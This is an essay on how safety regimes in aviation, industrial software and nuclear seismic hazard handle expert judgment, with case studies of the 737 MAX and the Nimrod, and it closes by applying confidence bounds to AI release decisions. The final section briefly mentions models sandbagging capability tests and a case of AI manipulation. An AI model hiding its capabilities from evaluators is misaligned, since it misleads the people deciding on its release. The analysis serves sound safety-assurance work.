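To avoid disputes, the FAA publishes a table of probabilities that manufacturers can use without further justification. The table gives a lavatory fire a probability of 2.5 in 10 million per flight, for example, and a cargo compartment fire 4 in 100 million. For some conditions, such as air colder than −70 °C, the table has no accepted value. A manufacturer must then assume that the condition is always present or justify its own figure with more than an expert's estimate.

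The FAA advises manufacturers to get its early agreement on how they will show compliance. The final record should describe the system's functions and boundaries and list its parts. For each failure condition, it should give the class, the probability, and the basis for the classification, such as an analysis or a flight test. It should also give the sources of failure rates, the support for assumptions, and the precautions against common causes of failure. A reviewer can then dispute one step without accepting or rejecting the engineer's whole opinion.

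### Why testing cannot certify critical software

A rule of this kind is harder to apply to software than to a part such as a pump, which wears out and fails at a rate engineers can measure. A program fails when an input exposes a mistake in it. In principle, testers could run the program long enough to measure how often that happens, but for the lowest permitted failure rates the test would take far too long.

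Suppose that a program fails at random at a constant rate of λ times per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, the testers need a run so long that a program with that rate would survive it only 5% of the time:

e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ.

If λ is one in a billion, t is about 3 billion hours, or roughly 340,000 years, without a single failure. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give the same rule, and a factor of 4.6 instead of 3 for 99% confidence. (The 4,600 attempts needed in the earlier example of AI manipulation come from the same arithmetic.)

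In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA looked for ways around this limit and found none that worked. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993. Butler and Finelli give the example of a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for its first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

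One possible shortcut is to extrapolate from how quickly a program improves as programmers fix its bugs. In an earlier experiment on six programs, the failure rate fell steeply with each fix. Butler and Finelli assumed that this trend would continue and calculated that testers would need from 45,000 to 680,000 years to find the last bug that had to be fixed.

Another idea is to have three teams write the program separately and let the three versions vote, so that the system fails only if at least two versions are wrong at once. This would be extremely rare if the versions failed independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, and found many more coincident failures than independence would predict. Programmers evidently tend to make mistakes in the same places. Butler and Finelli add that a test with no coincident failures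 would prove little, because three versions could run together for 100 years without one and still be hundreds of times less reliable than independence would imply.

Aviation regulators certify complex software mainly by examining how the manufacturer developed it. Under this approach, called development assurance, the manufacturer carries out planned work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and code. The work must be more rigorous if a malfunction would have worse effects. DO-178, the industry standard that the FAA recognises for software, has five levels. At level A, the most demanding, tests must show that each condition in a program's decision can change that decision's outcome by itself.

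Nobody has measured whether level A software fails less than once in a billion hours, and the arithmetic above shows that nobody could before the software enters service. Inferring a very low failure rate from a good process is itself an expert judgment. The experts who wrote the standard made that judgment once, in public, for every manufacturer, so an engineer on each project only has to show that the team followed the process. The record can largely settle that question, but not whether the process is good enough.

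This approach can also make people give up on measurement too quickly. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case. Because it won't be practical in every case, standards are unlikely to require it, and a developer who only follows the standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Measurement is feasible for less demanding targets. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 hours takes 30,000 hours of testing, which ten machines can run in about four months.

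### Integrity levels in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety functions in industry, such as a controller that opens a relief valve when a chemical reactor overheats. It assigns each function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level has two reliability targets, one for functions that act on demand and one for functions that run continuously. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the 95% rule to the continuous targets.

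| Level | Chance of failing when needed, below | Chance of failing per hour, below | Failure-free running needed to show the hourly figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 34,000 years |

Software takes on the safety integrity level (SIL) of the function it serves. Ladkin and Littlewood point out that the standard doesn't require anyone to demonstrate that the software meets the target. They think such demonstrations should be routine, but know of very few. Instead, the standard has tables that list development methods and mark each one, for each SIL, as highly recommended, recommended, not recommended, or with no recommendation either way. The higher the level, the more methods are highly recommended.

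Developers still choose among the methods, taking account of their experience and the size of the application. According to *Is it necessary to choose techniques and measures from those recommended*, a help page from the industrial controls maker Omron, developers who skip a highly recommended method or use one marked as not recommended should explain why during safety planning and get the assessor's agreement. Doing this during planning is useful because developers don't yet know which methods would produce awkward results.

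The tables constrain judgment less when their entries are vague. *Software-Richtlinien für IEC 61508* (Ladkin, 2010) criticizes some entries as far too general and others as very specific. "Formal methods" covers hundreds of mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software, while "reliability block diagrams" is a single technique. A developer could satisfy the "formal methods" entry with a great deal of work or very little, so someone has to judge whether the work was enough. Assessors try to make such judgments more uniform by using shared templates, like those in The 61508 Association's *CASS Guide 508 SW IEC61508 3 Software TOES* (2023).

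Developers sometimes want to skip the methods and rely on a product's past use. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client with logs of about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system, over three times what SIL 3 seems to need. They explain that the hours count only if the new application will give the system exactly the same distribution of inputs, which hardly anyone could show. For example, some software has a hidden maintenance mode that a particular input switches on. That input may never have appeared in the logs, but if the new application sends it, the safety function stops working.

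In another of their cases, developers assured the assessors that a program did not depend on satellite positioning at all. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. The developers knew the program better than anyone and had explicitly tried to avoid that dependency, so their judgment was about as well informed as it could be, but a cheap physical test showed that it was wrong.

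### A seismic hazard study, step by step

Lists of methods and similar older designs don't help much with earthquakes. A nuclear plant has to withstand shaking so rare that there may be no record of it at the site. Engineers estimate the yearly probability of such shaking from which faults are active, how large an earthquake each could produce, and how shaking weakens with distance, and experts disagree about all three.

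In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute each estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States. Their average estimates for the same sites differed widely. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Department of Energy and the institute set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to work out how such studies should be done. The committee, chaired by Robert Budnitz, reported in 1997 that many of the main pitfalls were in the procedures for using experts, not in the seismology. In the Livermore study, one expert's model predicted much stronger shaking than the others, and it dominated the average because the experts were weighted equally.

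In an invented example, a team is unsure which of two models of ground shaking is right, and whether the largest possible earthquake has magnitude 6.5 or 7.5. It draws a logic tree with a branch for each combination, and gives each option a weight that reflects how well the evidence supports it. Model A gets 0.7 and model B 0.3, while magnitude 6.5 gets 0.6 and magnitude 7.5 gets 0.4.

| Branch | Weight | Yearly chance of damaging shaking | Contribution to the mean |
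|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, magnitude 6.5 | 0.42 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.42 in 100,000 |
| Model A, magnitude 7.5 | 0.28 | 3 in 100,000 | 0.84 in 100,000 |
| Model B, magnitude 6.5 | 0.18 | 4 in 100,000 | 0.72 in 100,000 |
| Model B, magnitude 7.5 | 0.12 | 20 in 100,000 | 2.40 in 100,000 |

The mean is 4.38 in 100,000, and more than half of it comes from the branch with the smallest weight. If the team cut model B's weight from 0.3 to 0.1, the mean would fall by about 40%. The team can't determine the right weight by measurement, so the SSHAC guidelines focus on how the team chooses and defends the weights.

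The sponsor first chooses one of four study levels. At level 1, a small team reviews the literature and assigns the weights itself. At level 2, it also contacts the scientists who developed the competing models. At level 3, it brings them together in workshops to debate one another. At level 4, several experts or teams each build a complete set of weighted models, and a facilitator combines them. The NRC's 2012 guidelines recommend level 3 or 4 for nuclear plants. A level 3 study runs roughly as follows:

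1. The sponsor appoints an evaluation team and a peer review panel, and the team writes a plan.
2. At the first workshop, the team identifies the questions that affect the hazard most and the data that bear on them.
3. At the second, scientists present competing models and challenge one another's.
4. The team builds a preliminary logic tree and calculates the hazard.
5. At the third workshop, the team explains its preliminary choices and shows which ones change the result most.
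6. The team revises the model and writes the report, and the panel reviews it.

Each participant has a defined role. A proponent argues for a particular model, usually one they developed. A resource expert supplies data or specialist knowledge without arguing for anything. An evaluator must weigh all the models impartially and be prepared to give a low weight to any they have published themselves. One person can be a proponent and an evaluator at different times, but must make clear which role they are in. Ordinary expert panels mix these two roles, which makes it hard to tell whether a member is assessing the evidence or defending their own work.

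The evaluators aim to represent "the center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The centre is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range extends to the most extreme values still defensible on the evidence. The team doesn't have to agree on one model, which removes a common reason for experts to give in to the most senior person. The committee's original wording referred to the views that the informed scientific community would hold if it had done the study. The 2012 guidelines dropped this because nobody could check what such a community would think. The process relies on argument to expose the weaker models, whereas Cooke's method scores the experts.

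The peer review is "participatory" because the panel follows the study from the beginning. Its members attend the workshops and send written comments, which the team has to answer. If the team has overlooked a model, the panel can point this out while there is still time to include it. Raising the same problem after the report is finished would set the project back by years. The panel reviews both the technical work and the process, and its final letter of conclusions becomes part of the report. It decides whether the team considered the relevant evidence and justified its choices, but it doesn't have to agree with every weight. Reviewers who spend years with a team may lose some of their independence, so they are supposed to question the model without helping to build it.

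The report has to explain the options the team rejected as well as those it chose. A large level 3 study of earthquake sources in the central and eastern United States, published in 2012, included tables of the data sets the team considered, with notes on their quality and how much the team relied on them. A later team that disagrees with a weight can find the reasons for it and check whether new data undermine them.

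A careful process can still produce a wrong answer. A level 4 study for the planned waste repository at Yucca Mountain, completed in 1998, had to cover extremely rare events. For shaking with a yearly probability of one in 100 million, it implied peak accelerations of more than ten times gravity, which many scientists thought physically impossible at the site. The experts had described the variability of ground shaking with distributions that had no upper limit, which was reasonable for ordinary purposes but not for events this rare. Only later research on the strength of the rock showed how far off the figures were.

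### What the three regimes have in common

All three regimes limit the scope of a judgment and require reasons for it, but they differ in how they use conservative assumptions. In aviation, doubt generally makes the analysis more pessimistic, as when a manufacturer without data has to assume the worst weather. A SSHAC team is supposed to represent the uncertainty without leaning either way, and engineers add safety margins later, when they design the plant. This keeps the estimate separate from the decision about how cautious to be. If several experts each add a little caution, nobody can tell how much the final figure contains. The separation works only if someone adds the margin afterwards.

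The regimes also make particular people answerable for the judgment. In a level 3 study, the evaluation team has to take intellectual ownership of the model, so its members can't excuse a weight by saying that a proponent suggested it. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive's *Discipline guidance* asks industrial sites to give details in their safety reports of who is responsible for managing the design and maintenance of safety-related control systems, and to justify using anything other than a recognised standard such as IEC 61508. The third edition of that standard will have more detailed requirements on people's competence and on the independence of those who check the work. Voting on its first part closed on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's standards-tracking page *IEC 61508-1 ED3*.

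A judgment stays open to revision. Service data on a new aircraft system can justify relaxing a deliberately pessimistic assumption, for example by allowing longer intervals between checks. When a manufacturer modifies a certified aircraft, the FAA requires at least an assessment of how the change affects the existing safety analysis. For a small change, this may be a single statement that the analysis still applies. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the NRC told US nuclear plants to re-evaluate their earthquake hazard using current methods and data. Its 2018 update of the SSHAC guidelines explains how to decide whether an existing study is still adequate, partly by considering whether new data or models would change the calculated hazard enough to matter.

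## How certification regimes review the judgment that remains

Writing down the reasons for a judgment helps only if someone else reads them and is free to disagree. Choosing that reader is difficult because the people who know a design best usually work for the company that made it, and people with no stake in the result tend to know less. Regulators have tried several ways to make review both informed enough and independent enough.

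### Company engineers who act for the regulator

The FAA has too few engineers to check every finding on a new airliner, and US law lets it delegate much of the work. It appoints private engineers, called designated engineering representatives, to approve certain technical data on its behalf. Some are consultants, but many work for the manufacturer whose designs they approve. The FAA can end their appointments.

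Since 2009 Boeing has worked under a different arrangement, an Organization Designation Authorization, in which the FAA delegates authority to the company as a whole. Boeing selects its own employees, called unit members, to check its designs and make findings for the FAA. A law passed in 2020 gave the FAA a say in each appointment.

Most aviation authorities delegate in some form, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The review team had members from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, and none of its FAA members had worked on certifying the 737 MAX. The team thought that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged.

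The FAA was poorly placed to do that with Boeing. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated organisation, while the FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme. Unit members had to try to settle difficult questions inside the company first. They could contact the FAA directly only to understand a documented method, and then had to give the company a summary of the conversation. The team also found signs of undue pressure on unit members.

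### What EASA chooses to examine

European manufacturers also verify much of their own work, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) decides which parts to check again. Under EASA's non-binding guidance (EASA, 2019), the manufacturer divides its evidence into groups. For each group, EASA considers whether it is novel or complex, how well the manufacturer has performed before, and whether an undetected failure to comply would be critical to safety.

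Novelty depends partly on the company's experience. A technology that is routine elsewhere counts as novel for a manufacturer using it for the first time, and familiar work can count as novel if the company has lost the people who knew how to do it. Evidence counts as complex if, for example, it rests on a qualitative assessment with no commonly accepted method, or on an analysis so sensitive to its assumptions that the safety margin could be small. Engineering judgment in a very simple case doesn't count as complex.

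For a critical item, the criteria combine into these risk classes:

| Company's record | Neither novel nor complex | Novel or complex | Novel and complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Medium | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Poor or unknown | 3 | 4 | 4 |

In class 1, EASA does not verify the evidence. In class 2, it typically reviews a small part of it. In class 4, it reviews a large amount of it, interprets test results in detail and attends many of the tests. Non-critical items are never placed above class 3.

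A company with a good record can therefore settle a critical but routine question without EASA checking the answer. This resembles Cooke's practice of giving more weight to experts who have scored well, but EASA's information comes from audits and earlier projects, which are better evidence of how well a company follows the certification process than of how often its engineers' judgments are right.

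EASA takes part in some of these judgments itself instead of relying on the company's record. When pilots test a failure that affects an aircraft's handling, in flight or in a simulator, to classify its severity, EASA always takes part. Where a flight requirement depends on a pilot's subjective opinion, EASA's flight specialists give a second opinion. For most other items, the manufacturer proposes how closely EASA should look, and EASA's decision depends on the quality of the description it receives.

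### How far away the reviewer should be

IEC 61508, the industrial standard with four safety integrity levels, requires someone independent to assess whether a safety function is good enough. The assessor may be a person with no direct responsibility for the work, a department separate from those that did it, or an organisation that also has separate management and resources. The minimum degree of independence rises with the integrity level, and at the middle levels also with novelty, complexity and lack of experience.

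| Level | Familiar, simple design | Novel or complex design, or little experience |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Independent person | Independent person |
| SIL 2 | Independent person | Independent department |
| SIL 3 | Independent department | Independent organisation |
| SIL 4 | Independent organisation | Independent organisation |

ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for cars, has a similar scale. At the first step, the reviewer must be a different person from the author. At the second, the reviewer must not report to the same direct superior. At the third, the reviewer must come from a department or organisation that is independent in its management, its resources and its authority to release the product. A car maker can meet even the third requirement with its own staff.

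The car standard requires the most independent reviewer for every system's hazard analysis, however harmless the system turns out to be. The hazard analysis determines how strict all the later requirements are, so an engineer who rates a hazard too low also weakens every later review.

These scales measure organisational distance. They can't show whether a reviewer understands the design, has seen all the relevant documents, or will risk annoying a client by objecting. A colleague from the next department who doesn't mind being unpopular may be more willing to object than an assessor from another company who depends on the developer for future contracts.

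### Dissent on the record

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) developed two procedures for handling objections from its own staff. Under the non-concurrence process, an employee whose endorsement is required for a document can refuse to give it and explain why in writing. A manager must reply in writing, and both statements stay with the document.

An employee of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can object to an established agency position by filing a differing professional opinion. A small panel, including one member chosen from names the employee proposes, examines the objection and reports to a senior manager, who decides. The employee can appeal the decision and can ask the agency to publish the papers from the case.

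Michael Peck, a former NRC inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used both. He argued that newly studied faults near the plant could produce stronger shaking than its licence allowed for. The panel disagreed, and Peck lost his appeal in 2014. Losing the appeal doesn't prove he was wrong about the plant, and outsiders can now compare his reasons with the agency's. Unlike a SSHAC peer review panel, he objected after the agency had taken a position.

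Shortly before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, three unions representing its certification staff (PASS, NATCA and AFSCME) sent it a written objection to a plan to cut the share of certification resources spent on direct involvement in projects from about 40% to 15%. Their *Aircraft Certification “Transformation” Pre-Decisional Involvement Report* (2017) listed design errors that FAA staff had caught, including several in fuel systems. The unions also asked how engineers would keep their technical skills if they no longer took part in certification.

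The unions had jobs to protect, and a management representative said their account of the plan was incomplete. Management also agreed that the FAA should concentrate on the greatest risks. But the unions said managers listened to the objections and went ahead without addressing them.

### The 737 MAX and the four-second response

The 737 MAX was a new version of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines tended to push the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle (a high angle of attack). Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. A high reading from either of two angle-of-attack sensors was enough to activate it. If the pilots corrected the movement and the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again after five seconds.

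Boeing had to judge how dangerous it would be if MCAS activated by mistake. It assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds, taking one to recognise the problem and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would move a little over one degree in that time, which a pilot should have been able to overcome.

The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming and what to do. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no study that supported it. Three of those seconds date back decades, to when crews watched their autopilots constantly. In several FAA studies, private pilots took many seconds, and sometimes many minutes, to recognise and respond to malfunctions. A NASA study of airline pilots also found much longer times than the guidance assumed, even for events the pilots expected.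 Manufacturers had to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than one second, so they didn't have to defend the usual figure.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, lists four other assumptions about pilots that Boeing used on all its models. One was that pilots would immediately relieve any heavy force on the controls by adjusting the stabiliser. The assumptions were consistent with the FAA's rules and guidance, and Boeing relied on them to classify unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic. This classification greatly reduced the analysis Boeing had to do.

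Boeing tested the judgment in a simulator. Its engineers made the stabiliser move as MCAS would, and pilots dealt with the result. But the engineers didn't simulate a faulty sensor, which would also have set off a stick shaker (a device that rattles the control column to warn of a stall) and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. A crew with a faulty sensor would therefore face several confusing problems instead of the one clear problem the pilots had in the simulator.

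In a second calculation, Boeing had to show that a hazardous MCAS failure condition was rarer than 1 in 10 million. To meet the limit, it multiplied the probability of the failure by 1 in 1,000, for the chance that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its flight envelope. With that factor, the failure itself could be as likely as 1 in 10,000. The review team thought the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing test flights and didn't belong in this calculation.

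### A change that few reviewers knew about

Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also handled unacceptably near a stall at low speed, so in March 2016 Boeing decided to extend MCAS to low speeds. The new version could move the stabiliser much further.

According to the NTSB, pilots re-evaluated the hazards in a simulator after the change and concluded that their classification should stay the same. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after the version with only high-speed values. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case, so it did not revise the safety assessment. These accounts can both be true if the pilots reconsidered the judgment but the safety assessment included no analysis of it that an outsider could challenge.

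Boeing also judged that repeated activations would be no worse than one, because the crew would rebalance the aircraft after each one. This made the assessment depend even more on the assumption about how pilots would respond.

The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020), which audits the FAA, later compiled a timeline of the 737 MAX certification. AIN (2020), citing the timeline, reported that Boeing had not submitted certification documents on the change. FAA flight test staff knew of the change. However, key certification engineers and the staff who approved the level of pilot training told the inspector general that they did not, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*.

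The FAA at first kept the right to review MCAS itself, but late in the process it delegated final approval to Boeing. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that the FAA's certification engineers reviewed MCAS in detail only after the first crash, and that some of them did not fully understand how it worked until then.

Even a diligent reader would have struggled to understand MCAS from Boeing's submissions, because many were revisions of documents for the previous 737 and the description of MCAS was scattered across several documents. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, without the assumptions behind it, and too late to influence the design. MCAS was also removed from the draft operating manual for pilots during certification, so the FAA board that assessed training needs was not fully aware of it either.

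Boeing's engineers didn't regard MCAS as novel, partly because a version of it already flew on a military tanker. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought it should have counted as novel, since it differed from the tanker's version in important ways and used the stabiliser for a new purpose. Under a scheme like EASA's, the regulator would have looked at MCAS more closely if someone had described it as novel. EASA's separate guidance on simulator tests would have covered the "major" classification even if nobody had called MCAS novel, but EASA issued it in July 2019, after both crashes.

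### The crashes and the investigations

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with one angle-of-attack sensor reading about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds, and the crew corrected it. Later in the flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered every activation until the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another faulty reading led to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, which killed 157.

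A different Lion Air crew had faced the same fault on the first aircraft's previous flight. After several activations, the captain turned off the electric stabiliser controls, turned them back on, saw the problem return and turned them off for the rest of the flight, which landed safely. The three crews responded differently, and the NTSB found that none of their responses matched Boeing's assumptions. It recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure before they assume how a crew will respond.

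The official investigations largely agreed on the facts but drew different lessons. The Department of Transportation OIG (2021) found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that weaknesses in that process had led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. It also found that Boeing's delegated organisation did not ensure that unit members were independent enough.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, was harsher. It blamed faulty technical assumptions, a lack of transparency by Boeing's managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". It argued that if a compliant aircraft model could crash twice within five months, the regulatory system was flawed. The committee's senior Republicans said in a statement carried by AJOT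 that the FAA had followed its process, but that both the agency and Boeing had to re-evaluate the assumptions.

The four-second assumption was part of the guidance, so complying with the guidance did not protect the passengers. A reviewer checking Boeing's work against the guidance would have found that it conformed. Someone could have found the error only by asking whether the guidance was right about airline pilots, and no step in the process required that.

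### What changed afterwards

The FAA's *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information*, a notice signed in March 2026, explains the duty to disclose under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that changes an airliner's flight path or speed without a command from the crew. They must also disclose any handling problem that would break the rules if software did not correct it, and either requirement would have covered MCAS.

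As the design develops, a manufacturer must keep reporting any change that would "materially alter" what it has already submitted. The FAA interprets this to include anything that could affect its decision on how much to delegate or a certification assumption, such as one about pilots. A manufacturer would therefore have to disclose a change like the one in 2016 even if it thought the hazard class should stay the same. The FAA and the manufacturer must also reassess at several milestones whether a system has become novel or unusual.

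The Act also changed the rules on delegation. The FAA must now approve each new unit member, and managers face penalties for interfering with unit members' work. For critical design features, the FAA can't delegate findings or the review of safety assessments until it has checked the underlying assumptions about human behaviour. This last requirement comes closest to addressing the four-second error, provided the FAA is willing to question assumptions from its own guidance.

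These reforms are incomplete. In March 2026 the FAA's disclosure notice was still interim policy, and the agency was working on a binding rule. Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations from 2021 remain listed as open, including one to update the rule that lets a manufacturer certify a new version of an old aircraft mainly by examining what has changed. In 2024 an expert panel required by Congress found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against unit members, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoffs.

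Experiments that check assumptions about pilots also work only if the manufacturer doesn't interfere. A Senate Commerce Committee investigation found that Boeing "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the FAA was recertifying the MAX.

### The Nimrod safety case

The reviewers of the MAX lacked information, whereas the independent reviewer in an earlier British case did not read information it could have had. On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct. BAE Systems had recently prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence, with the research company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

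In the Nimrod Review, published in 2009, the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave examined how this had happened. He found that BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, while giving the ministry the impression that the work was complete. The safety case listed fire in the relevant part of the aircraft as improbable. QinetiQ signed off the work without having read BAE Systems' reports.

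On paper, the arrangement had the highest degree of independence in IEC 61508, since the adviser belonged to a separate organisation. But the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown for over 30 years. They treated the safety case as documentation of what they already believed, so they had little reason to look for defeaters. Haddon-Cave's recommendations led to a new regulator for military aviation, separate from the people who bought and operated the aircraft.

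### Judging the engineers instead of the machine

The sociologist John Downer doubts that better reviewing can fully solve this problem. In a 2010 paper on FAA certification, he argued that regulators can't assess a complex aircraft by reading about it. Tests and calculations need interpretation. Someone has to judge, for example, whether a test resembles real use, and good judgment depends on knowledge that engineers gain by working closely with the design and can't completely write down. A regulator's staff will always have less of this knowledge than the manufacturer's engineers.

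The regulator therefore delegates technical questions to people who have the necessary knowledge, and assesses whether those people are competent and honest. In Downer's view, it is regulating the engineers' trustworthiness while the public thinks it is regulating the technology. Hiring more inspectors would help only up to a point, because an inspector would almost have to become one of the designers to judge the design unaided. EASA's use of a company's record fits this description well.

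The 737 MAX supports only part of Downer's argument. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that if FAA technical staff had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded further analysis. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the control surface pilots use to raise the nose. If so, the FAA could have assessed this part of the aircraft, and failed because it lacked the facts. Downer's argument fits the four-second assumption better, since everyone involved trusted an unchecked figure from respected engineers.

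If certification depends on trust, that trust seems to have been well placed. The strongest evidence is that flying is very safe. In 2019 the team's chairman put the worldwide five-year average at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. The United States had lost one airline passenger in more than ten years.

In his 2024 book *Rational Accidents*, Downer accepts that airliners are extremely reliable but argues that this comes mostly from correcting judgments that prove wrong in service. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, airlines fly them enormous distances, and investigators study each crash so that engineers can remove its cause. A regulator can't get the same assurance from paperwork before a new design enters service.

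Service takes years to provide such evidence. By the 95% rule used earlier for software, showing that a new type has less than one fatal crash per 2.5 million flights takes about 7.5 million flights without one. A fleet of 400 aircraft, each making four flights a day, would need nearly 13 years to fly that many. The MAX had been in service for 17 months when the first one crashed.

As with software logs, those years count as evidence only if the design and its use stay much the same. The long record of earlier 737s revealed little about a function they did not have. Thirty years of service did not show that the Nimrod was safe either, partly because the RAF had modified it during that time, and partly because a small military fleet flies far fewer hours than the world's airliners.

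An AI model can handle millions of conversations a day, so its users will expose common faults much faster than airline passengers expose faults in aircraft. But a rare catastrophe may come without warning, and developers often replace a model within months, before it has a long record.

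## How far a conclusion may depend on a judgment

A developer has to decide whether to release a model before it has any record of use, so the decision depends partly on judgments that may be wrong. Even a small doubt about a decisive claim can matter more than the rest of the argument.

### A worst-case bound

Suppose an engineer is 99% sure that a protection system fails at most once in 10,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the system has to act. To work out the overall chance of failure, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, treat the cases where the engineer is right and wrong separately:

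risk = (chance of being right × risk if right) + (chance of being wrong × risk if wrong).

Usually nobody can say how badly the system will perform if the engineer is wrong. Robin Bloomfield, Bev Littlewood and colleagues therefore use a conservative bound, which assumes that the system would then fail every time. If x is the engineer's doubt and y is the failure probability the engineer believes in, the chance of failure on a demand can be as high as

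(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy.

If x is 1% and y is 1 in 10,000, the total is about 1 in 99. The engineer's doubt contributes about a hundred times as much to that total as the failure rate does.

To support a claimed failure probability of 1 in 1,000 from a belief in 1 in 10,000, the engineer needs x + y − xy to be at most 0.001, where x is the engineer's doubt about the belief and y is the believed failure probability. With y = 0.0001, x can be at most 0.0009/0.9999, or about 0.09%, so the engineer has to be about 99.91% confident. A more optimistic belief barely lowers the confidence required, since even an engineer who believes that the system never fails needs 99.9%.

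It would be hard to show that anyone is justified in being that confident. Under the 95% rule used earlier for software, an expert would need about 3,300 checked judgments without an error to show an error rate below 0.09%. For the limit of one in ten million that Buhl and colleagues gave as an illustration, the expert would need about 30 million, so no single judgment can support a limit like that on its own.

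The bound is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that a system that is worse than expected fails every time, which is rare. A developer can therefore rely on less confidence if there is separate evidence that the damage would be limited. If other evidence firmly established that the system fails at most once in 100 demands even when the engineer is wrong, 91% confidence would be enough to support the claim of 1 in 1,000. The aviation rules on latent failures work similarly. For an AI model, monitoring or restricted access could limit the damage, but only if those safeguards would still work when the judgment about the model is wrong.

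Judgment can also let engineers conclude more from a test. According to *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), a system that has run for some number of hours without failing has, in the absence of other information, about a 50% chance of running that long again. If engineers were already 95% confident that it contained no critical faults, they can expect it to run ten times as long again. They might then need only about 10,000 hours of testing for a new airliner, because at first they need assurance only for a few aircraft over a few months, and later service adds evidence. By the same reckoning, testing alone would take about a billion hours. Most of the saving comes from the short initial period of use, but the approach also depends on the 95% confidence, so the engineers have to justify that figure.

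### How a missed capability changes a test result

The same thing happens in the running example, where a developer argues that its model can't lift a non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The numbers here are invented. Before the test, evaluators think there is a 20% chance that the model has this capability. The test always gives a reassuring result for a model without the capability, but it also does so 5% of the time for a model that has it.

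Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would have the capability, and 10 of those would get a reassuring result. So would all of the 800 models without it. A reassuring result therefore leaves a chance of 10 in 810, or about 1.2%, that the model has the capability. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

(0.20 × 0.05) / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 1) ≈ 0.012.

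Weak capability elicitation or sandbagging would make a miss more likely.

| Chance that the test misses the capability | Capable models with a reassuring result | All models with a reassuring result | Chance that such a model is capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 810 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 100 | 900 | 11% |
| 100% | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |

In the last row, the evaluators learn nothing from the test. The test result looks the same in all three rows, so the developer can't use it to tell which row applies.

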